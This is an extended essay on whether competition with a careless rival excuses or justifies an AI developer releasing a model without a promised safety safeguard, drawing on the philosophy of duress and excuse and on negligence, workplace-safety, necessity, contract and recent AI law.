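Philosophers also disagree about whether duress is an excuse at all. In one of Sliwa's examples, a villain will kill someone's child unless the parent compliments his hideous sweater. The parent lies about the sweater, which needs no excuse because it is the right thing to do. But suppose the police intimidate a witness into giving false evidence that may send an innocent person to prison for years. If what they threatened him with was much less serious than that, he acts wrongly but may have an excuse.

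Threats can therefore justify some acts but only excuse others, depending partly on how the harm avoided compares with the harm done. Firm A could claim a justification if closing the company would do people more harm than the missing safeguard risks doing. Otherwise it has to rely on an excuse.

### What a market can threaten

Nobody has threatened to hurt Firm A's directors. Rival B hasn't told them to release early either, whereas the gangster tells the witness what to say. That difference may not matter much, because English law also recognises *duress of circumstances*, in which danger compels someone to commit a crime that nobody has demanded. For example, a driver might mount the pavement to escape an armed gang. But the danger must still be of death or serious injury, so losing customers doesn't qualify.

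The pressure in the usual cases is also unfair. Losing customers to a better product is fair, but some of Firm A's loss has an unfair cause if Rival B won customers by saving money on safety. To rely on that unfairness, Firm A would have to separate the customers it lost to Rival B's carelessness from those it lost because Rival B's model writes better code.

Market threats usually leave more time to escape. The witness may have a day to find protection, but a company can often see trouble coming for months and use that time to look for a loan, cut other spending, sell a division or merge. A company with six weeks' cash whose lender has just gone bankrupt comes much closer to having no alternative, though it would still have to consider a more limited release.

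It is less clear how much Firm A can rely on evidence that most companies would have done the same. The experiments and studies of competition help explain why firms cut corners. But in *What's your excuse?*, a Sidney Sussex College article about her work, Sliwa mentions, as a puzzle in its own right, the difference between explaining bad behaviour and excusing it. *Excuse, justification and collapse* is clearer on this point, because its standard of an ordinary reasonable person isn't a statistical average. In Plato's story of the Ring of Gyges, a ring makes its wearer invisible. Most people might steal if they had it and could never be caught, but the thefts would still be wrong.

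So an ordinary market threat meets few of the conditions for duress. The threat may well cause the breach, and in rare cases a firm may have no other option. Even then, duress does not excuse murder, which suggests that the excuse weakens as the harm to others grows, and Firm A's accident could kill people.

### Pressure the firm helped to create

Firm A chose to enter the race. It probably also sped up the race by releasing early in the past and promising investors rapid growth. If so, its position resembles that of the defendant in *R v Hasan* (2005), who had got involved with a violent drug dealer and claimed that the dealer had forced him to commit a burglary. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people can't use duress as a defence if they associated with criminals when they ought to have foreseen the risk of threats of violence.

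Firm A can answer that starting an AI company isn't like joining a gang. Anyone who opens a bakery chooses to compete, but still deserves some sympathy when a supermarket opens next door. Perhaps Firm A began when the industry was small and nobody was cutting corners. In *R v Shepherd* (1987), a man had joined a group of shoplifters and said they threatened him when he tried to leave. The Court of Appeal thought a jury should have considered duress, since he might not have known that the group was violent.

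This is a good answer to the charge that Firm A entered the industry, but it doesn't cover everything the firm did afterwards. A company that kept no reserves and borrowed heavily against a fixed launch date has made itself vulnerable to competitive pressure. *Excuse, justification and collapse* treats the loss of the excuse as a matter of degree, so that people who are seriously at fault for their own weakness can't get its full benefit but might keep part of it. A firm that joined the race reasonably and then managed its money badly could have a partial excuse of this kind.

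### Profiting from the breach

The first witness gains only safety by lying, whereas Firm A gains three months of sales. This makes the release look like the second witness's lie, or like giving in to temptation. In the Sidney Sussex article, Sliwa lists "it was too tempting" among the pleas that never work.

Whether Firm A faces a threat or a temptation depends on what we compare the outcome with. Robert Nozick suggested in *Coercion* (1969) that, roughly, a threat makes someone worse off than she would otherwise expect to be, while an offer makes her better off. Waiting may reduce Firm A's revenue from last year's level, but it may not leave Firm A with less than it has a right to, since nobody owes the company its customers.

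But a gain doesn't always cancel an excuse. Suppose the gangsters gave the first witness £500 after she had lied for them. She would still have the same excuse if she lied because of the threat. Similarly, if only early release could have saved Firm A, the firm doesn't lose its excuse merely because the release also made money.

The firm could limit its gain to support its claim that it wanted only to survive. If it needed $50 million to survive until the safeguard was ready, it could release the model to only enough customers to bring in that amount. If it couldn't limit the release, it could pay anything above $50 million into a fund for people the model injures. If it kept $200 million instead, its claim would be hard to defend.

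### Announcing the breach in advance

An excuse applies to something a person has already done, while a policy guides what people do next. If Firm A publishes a policy that lets its staff drop the safeguard whenever a rival does, it seems to be claiming a permission rather than an excuse. Hurd describes a traditional test that fits this contrast, in which we recommend justified acts to others but hope nobody copies excused ones.

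Legal theorists make a similar point by distinguishing *conduct rules*, which set out what the public may do, from *decision rules*, which set out how judges and other officials should treat people who have already acted. *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality* (Berman, 2003) uses this distinction to separate justified acts, which aren't crimes, from excused ones, which are crimes but don't lead to punishment. Firm A's policy looks like a conduct rule for its engineers. A rule that excused them would be a decision rule, applied after they had broken the policy.

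But people can predict their own failures without giving themselves permission to fail. Suppose a courier in a wartime resistance movement expects she would talk under torture. She tells her comrades so and asks them not to tell her any names. If the police catch her and she gives away the little she knows, her warning if anything strengthens her excuse, because she did what she could to limit the damage.

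A developer could write a policy in the same spirit, admitting that it might drop a safeguard if it faced closure and that doing so would be wrong. It would keep a large cash reserve, give outsiders the power to block a release, and ask the government to make the safeguard compulsory for everyone. This would leave room for an excuse if it later dropped the safeguard anyway. A policy that authorised early release would leave no such room, so the firm would have to defend it with one of the arguments for an override.

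An announced policy also needn't rule out an excuse for pressure that nobody foresaw. A firm might plan for a rival's launch and then lose its largest data centre in a flood the same week. It could reasonably ask people to consider the flood, which, unlike competition, the policy was not written to address.

### Whether a company can be under duress

If duress excuses people because terror overwhelms them, it seems that no company could ever claim it, because a company can't feel fear. Some directors may be terrified, but on their own behalf, and the company has millions of dollars and a legal department to help it resist pressure.

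The case for allowing companies an excuse starts from the fact that we blame them. Philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with goals and plans that don't reduce to those of its members. If Firm A can deserve blame as an agent, it would be odd if nothing could ever reduce that blame. On Gardner's account, an excuse requires only that the agent met the standard we could fairly expect of it, not that it felt fear.

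Some threats to companies are also threats to people. The American fruit company Chiquita paid a Colombian paramilitary group more than $1.7 million. It said it paid to protect its employees' lives, though in 2007 it pleaded guilty to an American criminal charge over the payments. Whether or not Chiquita's account was true, a company whose workers face death if it refuses to pay is in a position much like Janice's.

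Bankruptcy is different from a threat of death. When Firm A closes, its staff lose their jobs and its computers are sold. That may be a disaster for some of the staff, but nobody dies. Because a person has only one life, we make allowances for her when she fears death. It is doubtful that we should make the same allowances for a company that fears bankruptcy.

A company can also choose how well it stands up to pressure, whereas a timid witness didn't choose her temperament. Firm A decided how much cash to hold and whether its safety team could stop a launch. If it gives in because it rewarded managers only for speed, it is largely responsible for its own weakness. This seems the best reason to give companies less allowance than individuals, even if companies are agents.

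### The people inside the firm

An engineer at Firm A may have a much better excuse than the firm. Suppose her manager tells her to prepare the release without the safeguard or lose her job. She has a sick child who depends on her health insurance, and she can't count on finding work in time. Criminal law wouldn't treat the threat of dismissal as duress, but morally it is serious pressure from someone with power over her. If she prepares the release, she deserves less blame than a colleague who does it for a bonus.

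Firm A can't use her excuse, because in her case Firm A is the one making the threat. A gangster who forces a locksmith to open a house has no excuse for the burglary, even if the locksmith does.

The strength of an employee's excuse depends on her job and her alternatives. A safety engineer whose job is to object to dangerous releases should be firmer than someone in accounts. A well-known researcher with three other job offers has very little to fear, and neither does a chief executive who would leave with several million dollars. Even an engineer with a strong excuse for staying could perhaps put her objection in writing, or tell a regulator if she can do so safely.

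Excusing people who act under pressure causes a problem when everyone passes the pressure along. The engineer fears her manager, the manager fears the chief executive, and the chief executive fears the board, which fears the investors. If each of them had a full excuse, strangers would face a 2% risk of grave harm and nobody would be to blame. One answer is that the excuses get weaker towards the top, where people have more money and more say over the release. List and Pettit suggest another, which is to hold the company itself responsible, since otherwise people could avoid blame by dividing up a decision so that no one person made it.

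### Whether the border holds

This assumes that an excuse differs from a justification, which some legal philosophers doubt. Hurd discusses Greenawalt's article *The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse* (1984), which argues that the law shouldn't try to separate them systematically. Greenawalt would call an act justified if it was "warranted", meaning the person had good reasons for it at the time. Suppose a woman shoots at a man circling her house because she reasonably believes he has come to kill her, but he is there to read the meter. Greenawalt thinks she was justified, and that the meter reader was too if he shot back.

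Hurd replies that this confuses whether the act was wrong with whether the person was culpable. Wrongness depends on the best moral theory, regardless of what anyone believed, and only culpability depends on the person's beliefs. On Hurd's view, the woman did wrong but was not to blame. Greenawalt would likewise consider a release justified if it was based on excellent but misleading evidence about Rival B, while Hurd would only excuse it.

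They also differ over when others may step in. In one of Greenawalt's cases, John attacks Mike with a knife and Mike draws his own in self-defence. Both are weak, and Arnold is strong enough to grab their wrists and make them drop the knives. Greenawalt thinks Arnold may do so even though Mike's self-defence is justified. By analogy, a regulator that could stop Firm A and Rival B at once might be right to do so, even if Firm A would have been justified in releasing early if nobody could have stopped Rival B.

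Most theorists say that a justified act is one that wasn't morally wrong. Berman thinks this confuses a legal category with a moral one. On his account, a court that called Firm A's release justified would only be saying that it wasn't a crime. The release could still be wrong, because the law can permit wrongs. His objection leaves the moral distinction between justifying and excusing a breach in place, but it means that Firm A can't settle the moral question by winning in court.

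Bruno argues that no distinct class of excusing considerations separates excuses from justifications. The earlier examples suggest why someone might agree. A threat to a child justifies lying about a sweater, but a threat to Janice's son only excuses stealing from a hospital. So Firm A can't show that it has an excuse or a justification just by pointing to the kind of pressure it faced.

The most general doubt is the *collapse problem*, the subject of *Excuse, justification and collapse*. It seems that any excuse could be rewritten as a very narrow justification. We could say that perjury is wrong, but that it is permissible to lie in court under a credible threat that many people couldn't resist. Similarly, Firm A could say that leaving out a safeguard is wrong except when a careless rival is about to put the company out of business.

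The paper concludes that there is probably no neutral way to stop this in morality, and that we would probably need a substantive theory of which acts are wrong. The prospects are better in criminal law, it argues, because we can't fairly hold lawmakers and individuals to the same way of weighing reasons. For instance, a lawmaker deciding whether to permit perjury under threat can consider the effect on trials in general, but we can't fairly expect a frightened witness to give that effect as much weight. The lie can therefore remain a crime while the witness has an excuse.

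A developer's board has less room for an excuse than a frightened witness does. It makes rules for thousands of employees, has time to study the consequences, and knows that other developers will notice what it does. We can therefore expect it to weigh reasons more as a lawmaker does.

Writing the narrow rule doesn't help Firm A either. If its commercial losses don't outweigh the danger to strangers, describing those losses in more detail won't change that. The collapse problem makes the border hard to draw in general, but it doesn't give Firm A a new reason to release early.

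### How much of an excuse

A partial excuse fits the strongest cases best. Some legal defences work this way. In England, a killer whose mental condition substantially impaired his judgement or self-control may be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. Sliwa also accepts that excuses vary in strength, depending partly on how morally adequate the person's intention was.

*Excuse, justification and collapse* sets out Brink's formula, in which blame is how wrong an act was multiplied by how responsible the person was for it. Suppose filing a report late scores 5 for wrongness and leaving out a major safeguard scores 100, and that the threat of closure reduces Firm A's responsibility to 0.7. The late report then scores 3.5 for blame and the missing safeguard scores 70. Nobody can measure these things so exactly, but the same pressure can leave a firm with very little blame for one breach and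 a great deal for another.

On this approach, a firm that would only have lost some sales has almost no excuse. A firm has a real but partial excuse if it faced sudden closure through no fault of its own and had tried to borrow, warned the public and limited the release. It is hard to describe a realistic case in which competition would remove all the blame, because a company nearly always has some control over its finances, its schedule and the size of its launch. An engineer who would otherwise lose her child's medical care could come much closer to being fully excused.

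Firm A might also offer an excuse for reasons other than escaping blame. *Excuses, Excuses* (Baron 2007) suggests that people make excuses for more reasons than Austin mentions, and connects them with the rules of civility. A guest who arrives late and blames the train is partly telling her host that she knows she should have been on time. A developer could do the same by admitting that it owed people the safeguard, explaining why it failed to provide it and giving a date for finishing it. A firm that says "Our rivals left us no choice" does the opposite if it means that it has nothing to apologise for.

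Any excuse also becomes weaker with repeated use. The first time Rival B released without a safeguard, Firm A might have had little cash and no plan. By the next release, Firm A knows how Rival B behaves and has had time to save money, begin the safety work sooner and press for a rule that binds them both. If it has done none of that, it can't claim again that the pressure surprised it.

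## How the law treats cost and competition as defences

Courts and regulators have heard pleas like Firm A's from mine owners, cotton mills and tugboat companies. A legal ruling doesn't prove what is morally right, but judges have had to decide real cases and give reasons. They give the cost of a precaution great weight under some duties and hardly any under others. They have been much less willing to let a firm defend itself by citing its rivals.

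### Weighing cost against danger

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York harbour and sank. A tug's crew had disturbed its moorings, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended.

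Hand made the owner's duty depend on the chance that the barge would break away (*P*), the loss if it did (*L*) and the burden of taking precautions (*B*). Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a study aid, gives the rule that became known as the *Hand formula*, under which the owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand found the owner partly at fault. The harbour was busy with wartime traffic, and he thought an owner should expect people working in such a hurry to be careless. Their haste made an accident more likely, so it was a reason for the owner to take more care.

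Suppose now that an accident with Firm A's model would do $100 billion of damage, ten times the figure used earlier, and that three months' delay would cost Firm A $5 billion. The safeguard cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.2%, so it saves on average

(0.02 − 0.002) × $100 billion = $1.8 billion.

The delay costs more than that, so Firm A may release under the Hand formula. This calculation follows the modern version of the rule, which compares the cost of an extra precaution with the harm it prevents. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test was somewhat different. If Firm A multiplied the whole 2% risk by the loss, as Hand's wording suggests, it would get $2 billion and could still release.

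Adding everyone's losses together is controversial. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who would bear the greatest burden and the person with the greatest expected loss. If a million people own equal shares in Firm A, the delay costs each of them $5,000. If an accident would hurt 1,000 people, who could be any of the world's 8 billion, the safeguard is worth about 23 cents to each person beforehand, and the comparison favours Firm A. If the only people in danger are the 1,000 living beside a particular chemical plant, the safeguard is worth $1.8 million to each of them, which outweighs each owner's $5,000. Under this version, Firm A would have to find out whom its model endangers before it could value the safeguard.

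A firm that passes the Hand formula might still have to pay for the harm it causes. American courts make companies that blast rock with explosives pay for the damage, however careful they were. If a court applied the same rule to a dangerous AI model, Firm A could release it without being negligent and still owe $100 billion after an accident.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law gives more weight to the people in danger. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it had been "reasonably practicable" for a mine's owner to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. According to the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) guidance to inspectors, the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The owner may leave out the precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A mine owner therefore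 can't refuse to spend £110 to remove a risk valued at £100 merely because the precaution costs more.

The owner also has to prove the disproportion. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the presumption is that the firm should take the precaution, but in an American negligence case the injured person normally has to prove that the firm should have done more. That difference may decide the case when nobody knows the true figures, as with a new AI model.

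HSE has no fixed formula for when a disproportion is gross, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives some rules of thumb. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, a firm must take a precaution that costs up to three times the value of the harm it prevents.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies such a factor to a chemical plant. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. At HSE's values for deaths and injuries, eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. With a factor of 10, which HSE thinks is about the highest likely, the company might have to spend around £93,000.

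For Firm A, the factor decides the answer:

| Disproportion factor | Firm A must spend up to | Must it accept a $5 billion delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the Hand formula) | $1.8 billion | No |
| 2 | $3.6 billion | No |
| 3 | $5.4 billion | Yes |
| 10 | $18 billion | Yes |

The delay costs about 2.8 times what the safeguard saves. Firm A would argue for a factor of 2, because each member of the public faces only a tiny risk. But HSE also thinks the judgement should reflect the chance of many people dying at once, since society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. An accident with 1,000 victims seems to call for a factor higher than 2, and Firm A would have to wait if the factor were 3 or more.

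Some judges have criticised the gross disproportion test. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a safety trade magazine, discusses *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), in which workers sued over deafness caused by noisy factories. The two dissenting judges referred to gross disproportion, but Lord Mance, who found for the employers, thought the test added something to the words "reasonably practicable" that Parliament hadn't put there. If he is right, British law is closer to the Hand formula than HSE's guidance suggests.

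Some British safety duties do not allow employers to weigh cost against risk. HSE (2013) noted that certain health and safety regulations impose a strict duty, so an employer could be liable even if it had done everything reasonably practicable.

### Which costs count

HSE does not treat a company's ability to afford a precaution as a legitimate factor in assessing its cost, even if the company says the precaution would bankrupt it. HSE's reason is that it has to give firms a "level playing field". The delay therefore counts as $5 billion whether Firm A has $6 billion in the bank or $60 billion. Otherwise a badly run mine could lawfully be more dangerous than a well-run one, and would gain an advantage over it.

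The $5 billion may also be too high. HSE's checklist distinguishes production that a firm loses for good from production that it postpones. For postponed production, the firm may count little more than the interest. Oil that stays in the ground during platform repairs, for example, isn't lost. Suppose $4 billion of Firm A's loss is sales it would still make three months later. At 6% interest a year, postponing them costs $60 million, so the whole delay costs $1.06 billion. That is less than the $1.8 billion the safeguard saves, so Firm A would have to wait even under the Hand formula.

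Firm A will reply that its customers won't wait, because Rival B's model is already on sale. HSE's guidance, written for factories and oil platforms, doesn't cover customers who switch to a rival. If permanently lost sales count as lost production, Rival B's haste can raise the cost of Firm A's safeguard. An inspector might avoid this by counting only the losses that would remain if every firm had to take the same precaution. That fits the idea of a level playing field, but HSE doesn't state this explicitly.

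HSE also says that a safety measure may move a risk to someone else. An extractor fan protects workers from fumes but may blow them at people in the street. When both risks come from the same hazard, HSE subtracts the new risk from the benefit of the measure. Firm A could argue that waiting has a similar effect, by moving customers from its own model to a more dangerous one. This argument is respectable because it compares one danger with another and doesn't rely on the firm's revenue. But HSE counts only risks that a firm can control or reduce through its own business, and Firm A doesn't run Rival B. Firm A would need evidence that its delay, like the fan, puts people in danger.

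A firm's case must also hold if its estimates are somewhat wrong. According to the checklist, estimates about major accidents can be off by a factor of three or more, so narrowly exceeding the limit isn't convincing. Even with a factor of 2, the cost of Firm A's delay exceeds the limit by only about 40%. If the safeguard prevented three times as much harm as Firm A estimates, or $5.4 billion, the Hand formula would require it too.

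### Doing whatever is feasible

For some dangers at work, the United States Congress went further and ruled out weighing costs against benefits. The leading case is *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), about dust in cotton mills. Breathing the dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", and at least 35,000 current and former mill workers, about 1 in 12, had the most disabling form. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set dust limits that it expected to cost the industry $656.5 million. The mill owners argued that OSHA had to show the benefits were worth the money.

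The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The statute told OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible", and the Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done". Congress had already decided that workers' health came before any cost except one that made protection unachievable, and OSHA couldn't strike a different balance.

Congress included the word "feasible" to protect business. Senator Peter Dominick had worried that an earlier draft, taken literally, could close every business in the country, since no job is free of danger. OSHA respected this restriction when it rejected a union's request for a stricter dust limit because the industry didn't have the technology to meet it, and when it set a looser limit for weaving than for making yarn. But it didn't relax the rule merely because compliance was expensive. During the debates in Congress, Senator Ralph Yarborough had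 asked "too expensive for whom?" about safety equipment, with widows and men in wheelchairs in mind.

A rule can be feasible even if some firms can't survive it. OSHA expected that "some marginal employers may shut down" but that the industry as a whole would cope, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place in 1981. In *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already accepted that a safety rule might put an employer out of business if that employer had lagged behind the rest of the industry in protecting its workers.

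There are good reasons to judge feasibility for the industry as a whole rather than for each firm. If a rule had to be affordable for every firm, the dust limit at every mill would depend on the finances of the weakest one. Firms that had already bought ventilation would also have to compete with one that had saved the money. If only one mill installs fans, it may lose customers to a cheaper mill, but if every mill has to install them, prices can rise to cover the cost. Researchers who studied a stricter dust limit for OSHA expected it to cost $2.7 billion and predicted that the market would adjust in this way.

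Competition still matters at the industry level. The judges in *Hodgson* thought OSHA could consider whether a rule would threaten an industry's competitive structure, for instance by leaving a few large firms in control. The D.C. Circuit (2017) upheld OSHA's limits on silica dust. OSHA only had to show that a typical firm could probably meet the limit in most of its operations. Trade groups had said the rule was too expensive, but according to ISHN's *Silica rule survives legal challenge*, the court held that it wouldn't threaten the industry's existence or cause "massive dislocation".

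A similar rule for AI would probably require Firm A's safeguard. A typical developer could finish it in three months, and a delay that short would not make the industry collapse. The rule would still be feasible even if Firm A alone went bankrupt.

Firm A can fairly object that OSHA binds everyone, whereas nobody is making Rival B wait. The cotton mills' competitors faced the same cost, and the prediction that prices would rise depended on this. So the feasibility cases are better evidence that a government may impose an expensive safeguard on all developers than that one developer must adopt it alone.

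OSHA also has to find a significant risk before it can demand whatever is feasible. The court in the silica case used a benchmark of 1 in 1,000, and at the old limit about 85 workers in 1,000 would have died of lung disease caused by the dust. Firm A's danger is spread much more thinly, so each person's risk may be only about 1 in 400 million. A regulator that considered only that individual risk might never reach the question of feasibility.

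### What the rest of the industry does

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm came up. Each lost a barge off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, and four other tows had sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater, but neither tug had a working radio. Their owner had never supplied radios, and few other tug companies did.

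Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice usually shows what is reasonable, but that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device and can't set its own test. Some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". If Firm A is sued after an accident, it can't defend itself just by showing that no other developer uses the safeguard.

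The facts of the case were less extreme than that sentence suggests, because one tug line did supply radios, and Hand could say that it was right and the others too slack. A radio was also cheap, while Firm A's safeguard costs $5 billion. Hand held only that competitors' neglect of a precaution doesn't settle whether a firm must take it.

HSE takes the same view and warns that even a universal industry practice may fall short of what the law requires. It gives good practice much more weight when a firm wants to do less than that practice requires. A firm can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid an accepted precaution unless it has an alternative that is at least as effective. If three other developers had already built the safeguard and inspectors had accepted it as good practice, Firm A's calculation about the $5 billion would hardly matter.

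*Baker v Quantum Clothing* shows how an ordinary employer can still benefit from following common industry practice. The factories had largely kept to the official guidance of the time, which tolerated noise that later experts considered harmful, and most of the employers won. The employers who won had reasonably believed that they were doing enough, whereas Firm A knows that its model is ten times as dangerous without the safeguard.

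In the late 1960s Ford was hurrying to develop a small car to compete with Japanese imports and American rivals. Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, says Ford sold the Pinto even though it routinely failed rear-end collision tests. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Pinto fire that killed a woman and badly burned a boy. There was evidence that Ford could have fixed the design cheaply but had put this off after weighing lives against profits.

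This is hard to reconcile with the Hand formula, which seems to encourage firms to do exactly that weighing. Part of the explanation is that the repair was cheap, and a firm that omits a cheap repair for a serious danger is negligent under the formula. But jurors may also dislike the calculation itself. Even if it were accurate, a memo at Firm A comparing $5 billion of revenue with $1.8 billion of harm to strangers might badly damage the firm's case in court.

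English courts treat "cost-cutting at the expense of safety" as an aggravating factor under the Sentencing Council's guideline on health and safety offences, in force since 2016. They should also set the fine so that breaking the law isn't cheaper than taking the precautions. They should consider whether the fine would put the company out of business, but may accept that result in some bad cases. In *R v F Howe & Son* (1999), the court held that a company's size and financial strength don't affect the care it must take.

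A 98% chance that nobody gets hurt isn't a defence to these offences either. HSE notes that the Court of Appeal, in a case about the Science Museum, held that a "risk" means the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor needn't prove that anyone was injured. If this law applied to Firm A's release, the firm's wish to keep up with Rival B would explain the breach but wouldn't reduce the sentence, and the money the firm saved would probably increase the sentence.

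### Promises that become expensive

A developer that has promised a safeguard may argue that changed circumstances release it from the promise. Under English contract law, they do so only if they make performance radically different from what the parties agreed, so hardship and loss are not enough. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), a builder had agreed to build 78 houses in eight months for a fixed price. Labour was scarce and the work took 22 months, at a loss, but the House of Lords held the builder to the contract.

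American law is similar. The official comment to the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted for sales of goods, says that increased cost alone is no excuse. A fixed price is meant to cover the risk that the market rises or collapses. Extreme cases can be exceptions. In *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916), a contractor had agreed to take all the gravel for a bridge from one piece of land. A California court excused him from taking the gravel that remained because it was under water and would have cost ten to twelve times as much as usual to extract.

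Some legal systems allow a middle course. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, an international set of model rules for commercial contracts, a party facing exceptional and unforeseeable hardship may ask to renegotiate, but asking doesn't by itself entitle it to stop performing.

Much like Hobbes's view of promises, these rules don't let a developer drop a promised safeguard because of competition it could foresee. Losing some customers also doesn't make the safeguard a different task from the one the developer promised.

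The comparison is limited because the parties to a contract choose how to divide its risks. The builder could have asked for a clause that raised his price if wages rose, and the council could have refused or paid for it. People in danger from Firm A's model never negotiated with the firm. If anything, this makes it harder for Firm A to argue that those people took on the risk of its losing customers.

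### Necessity

A firm might admit that it broke a safety law but plead *necessity*, the defence that it did so to prevent something worse. This defence resembles the lesser-evil argument and overlaps with duress.

The most famous English case is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). After their yacht sank, three men and a cabin boy drifted for weeks in a small boat. Two of the men killed the boy, who was already very ill, and all three ate him. They would probably have died otherwise. The court convicted the two of murder and asked who could judge such a necessity when the man deciding stood to save his own life. The Crown then reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. The judges had rejected necessity as a justification, but the short sentence worked rather like an excuse.

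Firm A has the same difficulty to a lesser degree, because it decides how dangerous Rival B is and makes money if it decides that Rival B is very dangerous.

Germany's criminal code separates necessity that justifies an act from necessity that only excuses the person who commits it. Under section 34, an act is justified if it averts an imminent danger and the interest it protects, which can be property, substantially outweighs the one it harms. Under section 35, an act is still wrong, but the person is excused if he was saving himself, a relative or someone close to him from an imminent danger to life, limb or liberty. Danger to property doesn't qualify, and someone who caused the danger himself can generally be expected to face it. Lost revenue therefore couldn't excuse Firm A. It could in principle count towards a justification, but it would hardly outweigh the lives of strangers.

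The American *Model Penal Code* treats necessity as a justification. The harm avoided must be greater than the harm the law is trying to prevent, and lawmakers must not have already settled the choice. Under the second condition, if lawmakers had heard developers argue that rivals abroad would overtake them and had still passed a statute requiring Firm A's safeguard, Firm A couldn't use the same argument to claim necessity in court.

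Canada's Supreme Court took the other view in *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), treating necessity as an excuse for people who face an imminent danger and have no reasonable legal way out. The defendants were smuggling cannabis from Colombia to Alaska and had put ashore in Canada because a storm had put their ship in danger. Courts may therefore agree on roughly when necessity applies but disagree about whether the act was right.

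International law also recognises necessity as a defence for states. States have no government above them, and developers in different countries may not have one above them either. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may rely on necessity only if breaking its obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community. The state also cannot use the defence if it helped to create the situation.

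The Commission's example of a good case is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, but only after other attempts to limit the spill had failed. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's defence in 1997. Hungary had agreed to build a dam project on the Danube with Czechoslovakia, but abandoned its part because it feared environmental damage. The court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found that the danger was too uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

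An economic interest can count as essential if a whole country depends on it, though tribunals have disagreed about when. After its economy collapsed in 2001, Argentina broke its commitments to foreign gas investors. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected Argentina's plea of necessity, partly because the country's own policies had contributed to the crisis. The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) found that Argentina wasn't liable for breaches during about 17 months of the same crisis, relying partly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty.

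If a similar rule applied to Firm A, a plea of necessity for early release would probably fail the first condition, because the firm could instead offer Rival B its safeguard or release the model to only a few customers. The plea might also fail because Firm A had helped to start the race. Under the Commission's articles, even a successful plea lasts only as long as the necessity. The obligation then applies again, and whether compensation is owed remains open.

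The law of treaties comes closer to the complaint that rivals are breaking the rules. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one party may allow others to suspend a treaty. If one country raises tariffs that it promised to keep low, its partner may be able to do the same. But the Convention makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. If one army mistreats its prisoners, the other still may not mistreat the prisoners it holds, because those prisoners didn't break the rules. Outsiders could likewise argue that Rival B's breach doesn't permit Firm A to put them at risk, because they didn't break the rules either.

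### Laws written for AI developers

Recent laws on advanced AI give developers no general permission to do less on safety because their rivals do less, but some let developers decide for themselves how much to do.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to things such as public health and safety. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to go ahead with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add protections, restrict the model or keep it off the market, with no exception for a risk that a competitor is already taking.

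The company helps define "acceptable", since it writes its own criteria and has to justify them. Industry practice can influence which protections count as appropriate, though the Code allows for measures beyond the current state of the art. A developer could try to include its rivals' conduct in its criteria, but it would have to persuade European officials that a danger is acceptable because another developer has already created a similar one.

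A signatory may skip some steps, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, which can be another company's. The reference model must either have gone through the full process with acceptable results or have been on the market before the Code came out. The signatory must also know enough about it and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. So Firm A could rely on a rival's model known to be safe, but it couldn't point to Rival B's 3% risk.

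California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious incidents. If Firm A promised the safeguard in its framework but released its model without it because of Rival B, Firm A would break the law, and the statute contains no defence based on competition.

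But SB 53 doesn't set a required level of safety for models. Firm A could change its framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could even write a framework that made the safeguard depend on what rivals did, and the law would then hold it to that weaker promise. The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million for each violation, when the delay would cost $5 billion. An English judge following the sentencing guideline would want a fine that made the breach more expensive than the safeguard.

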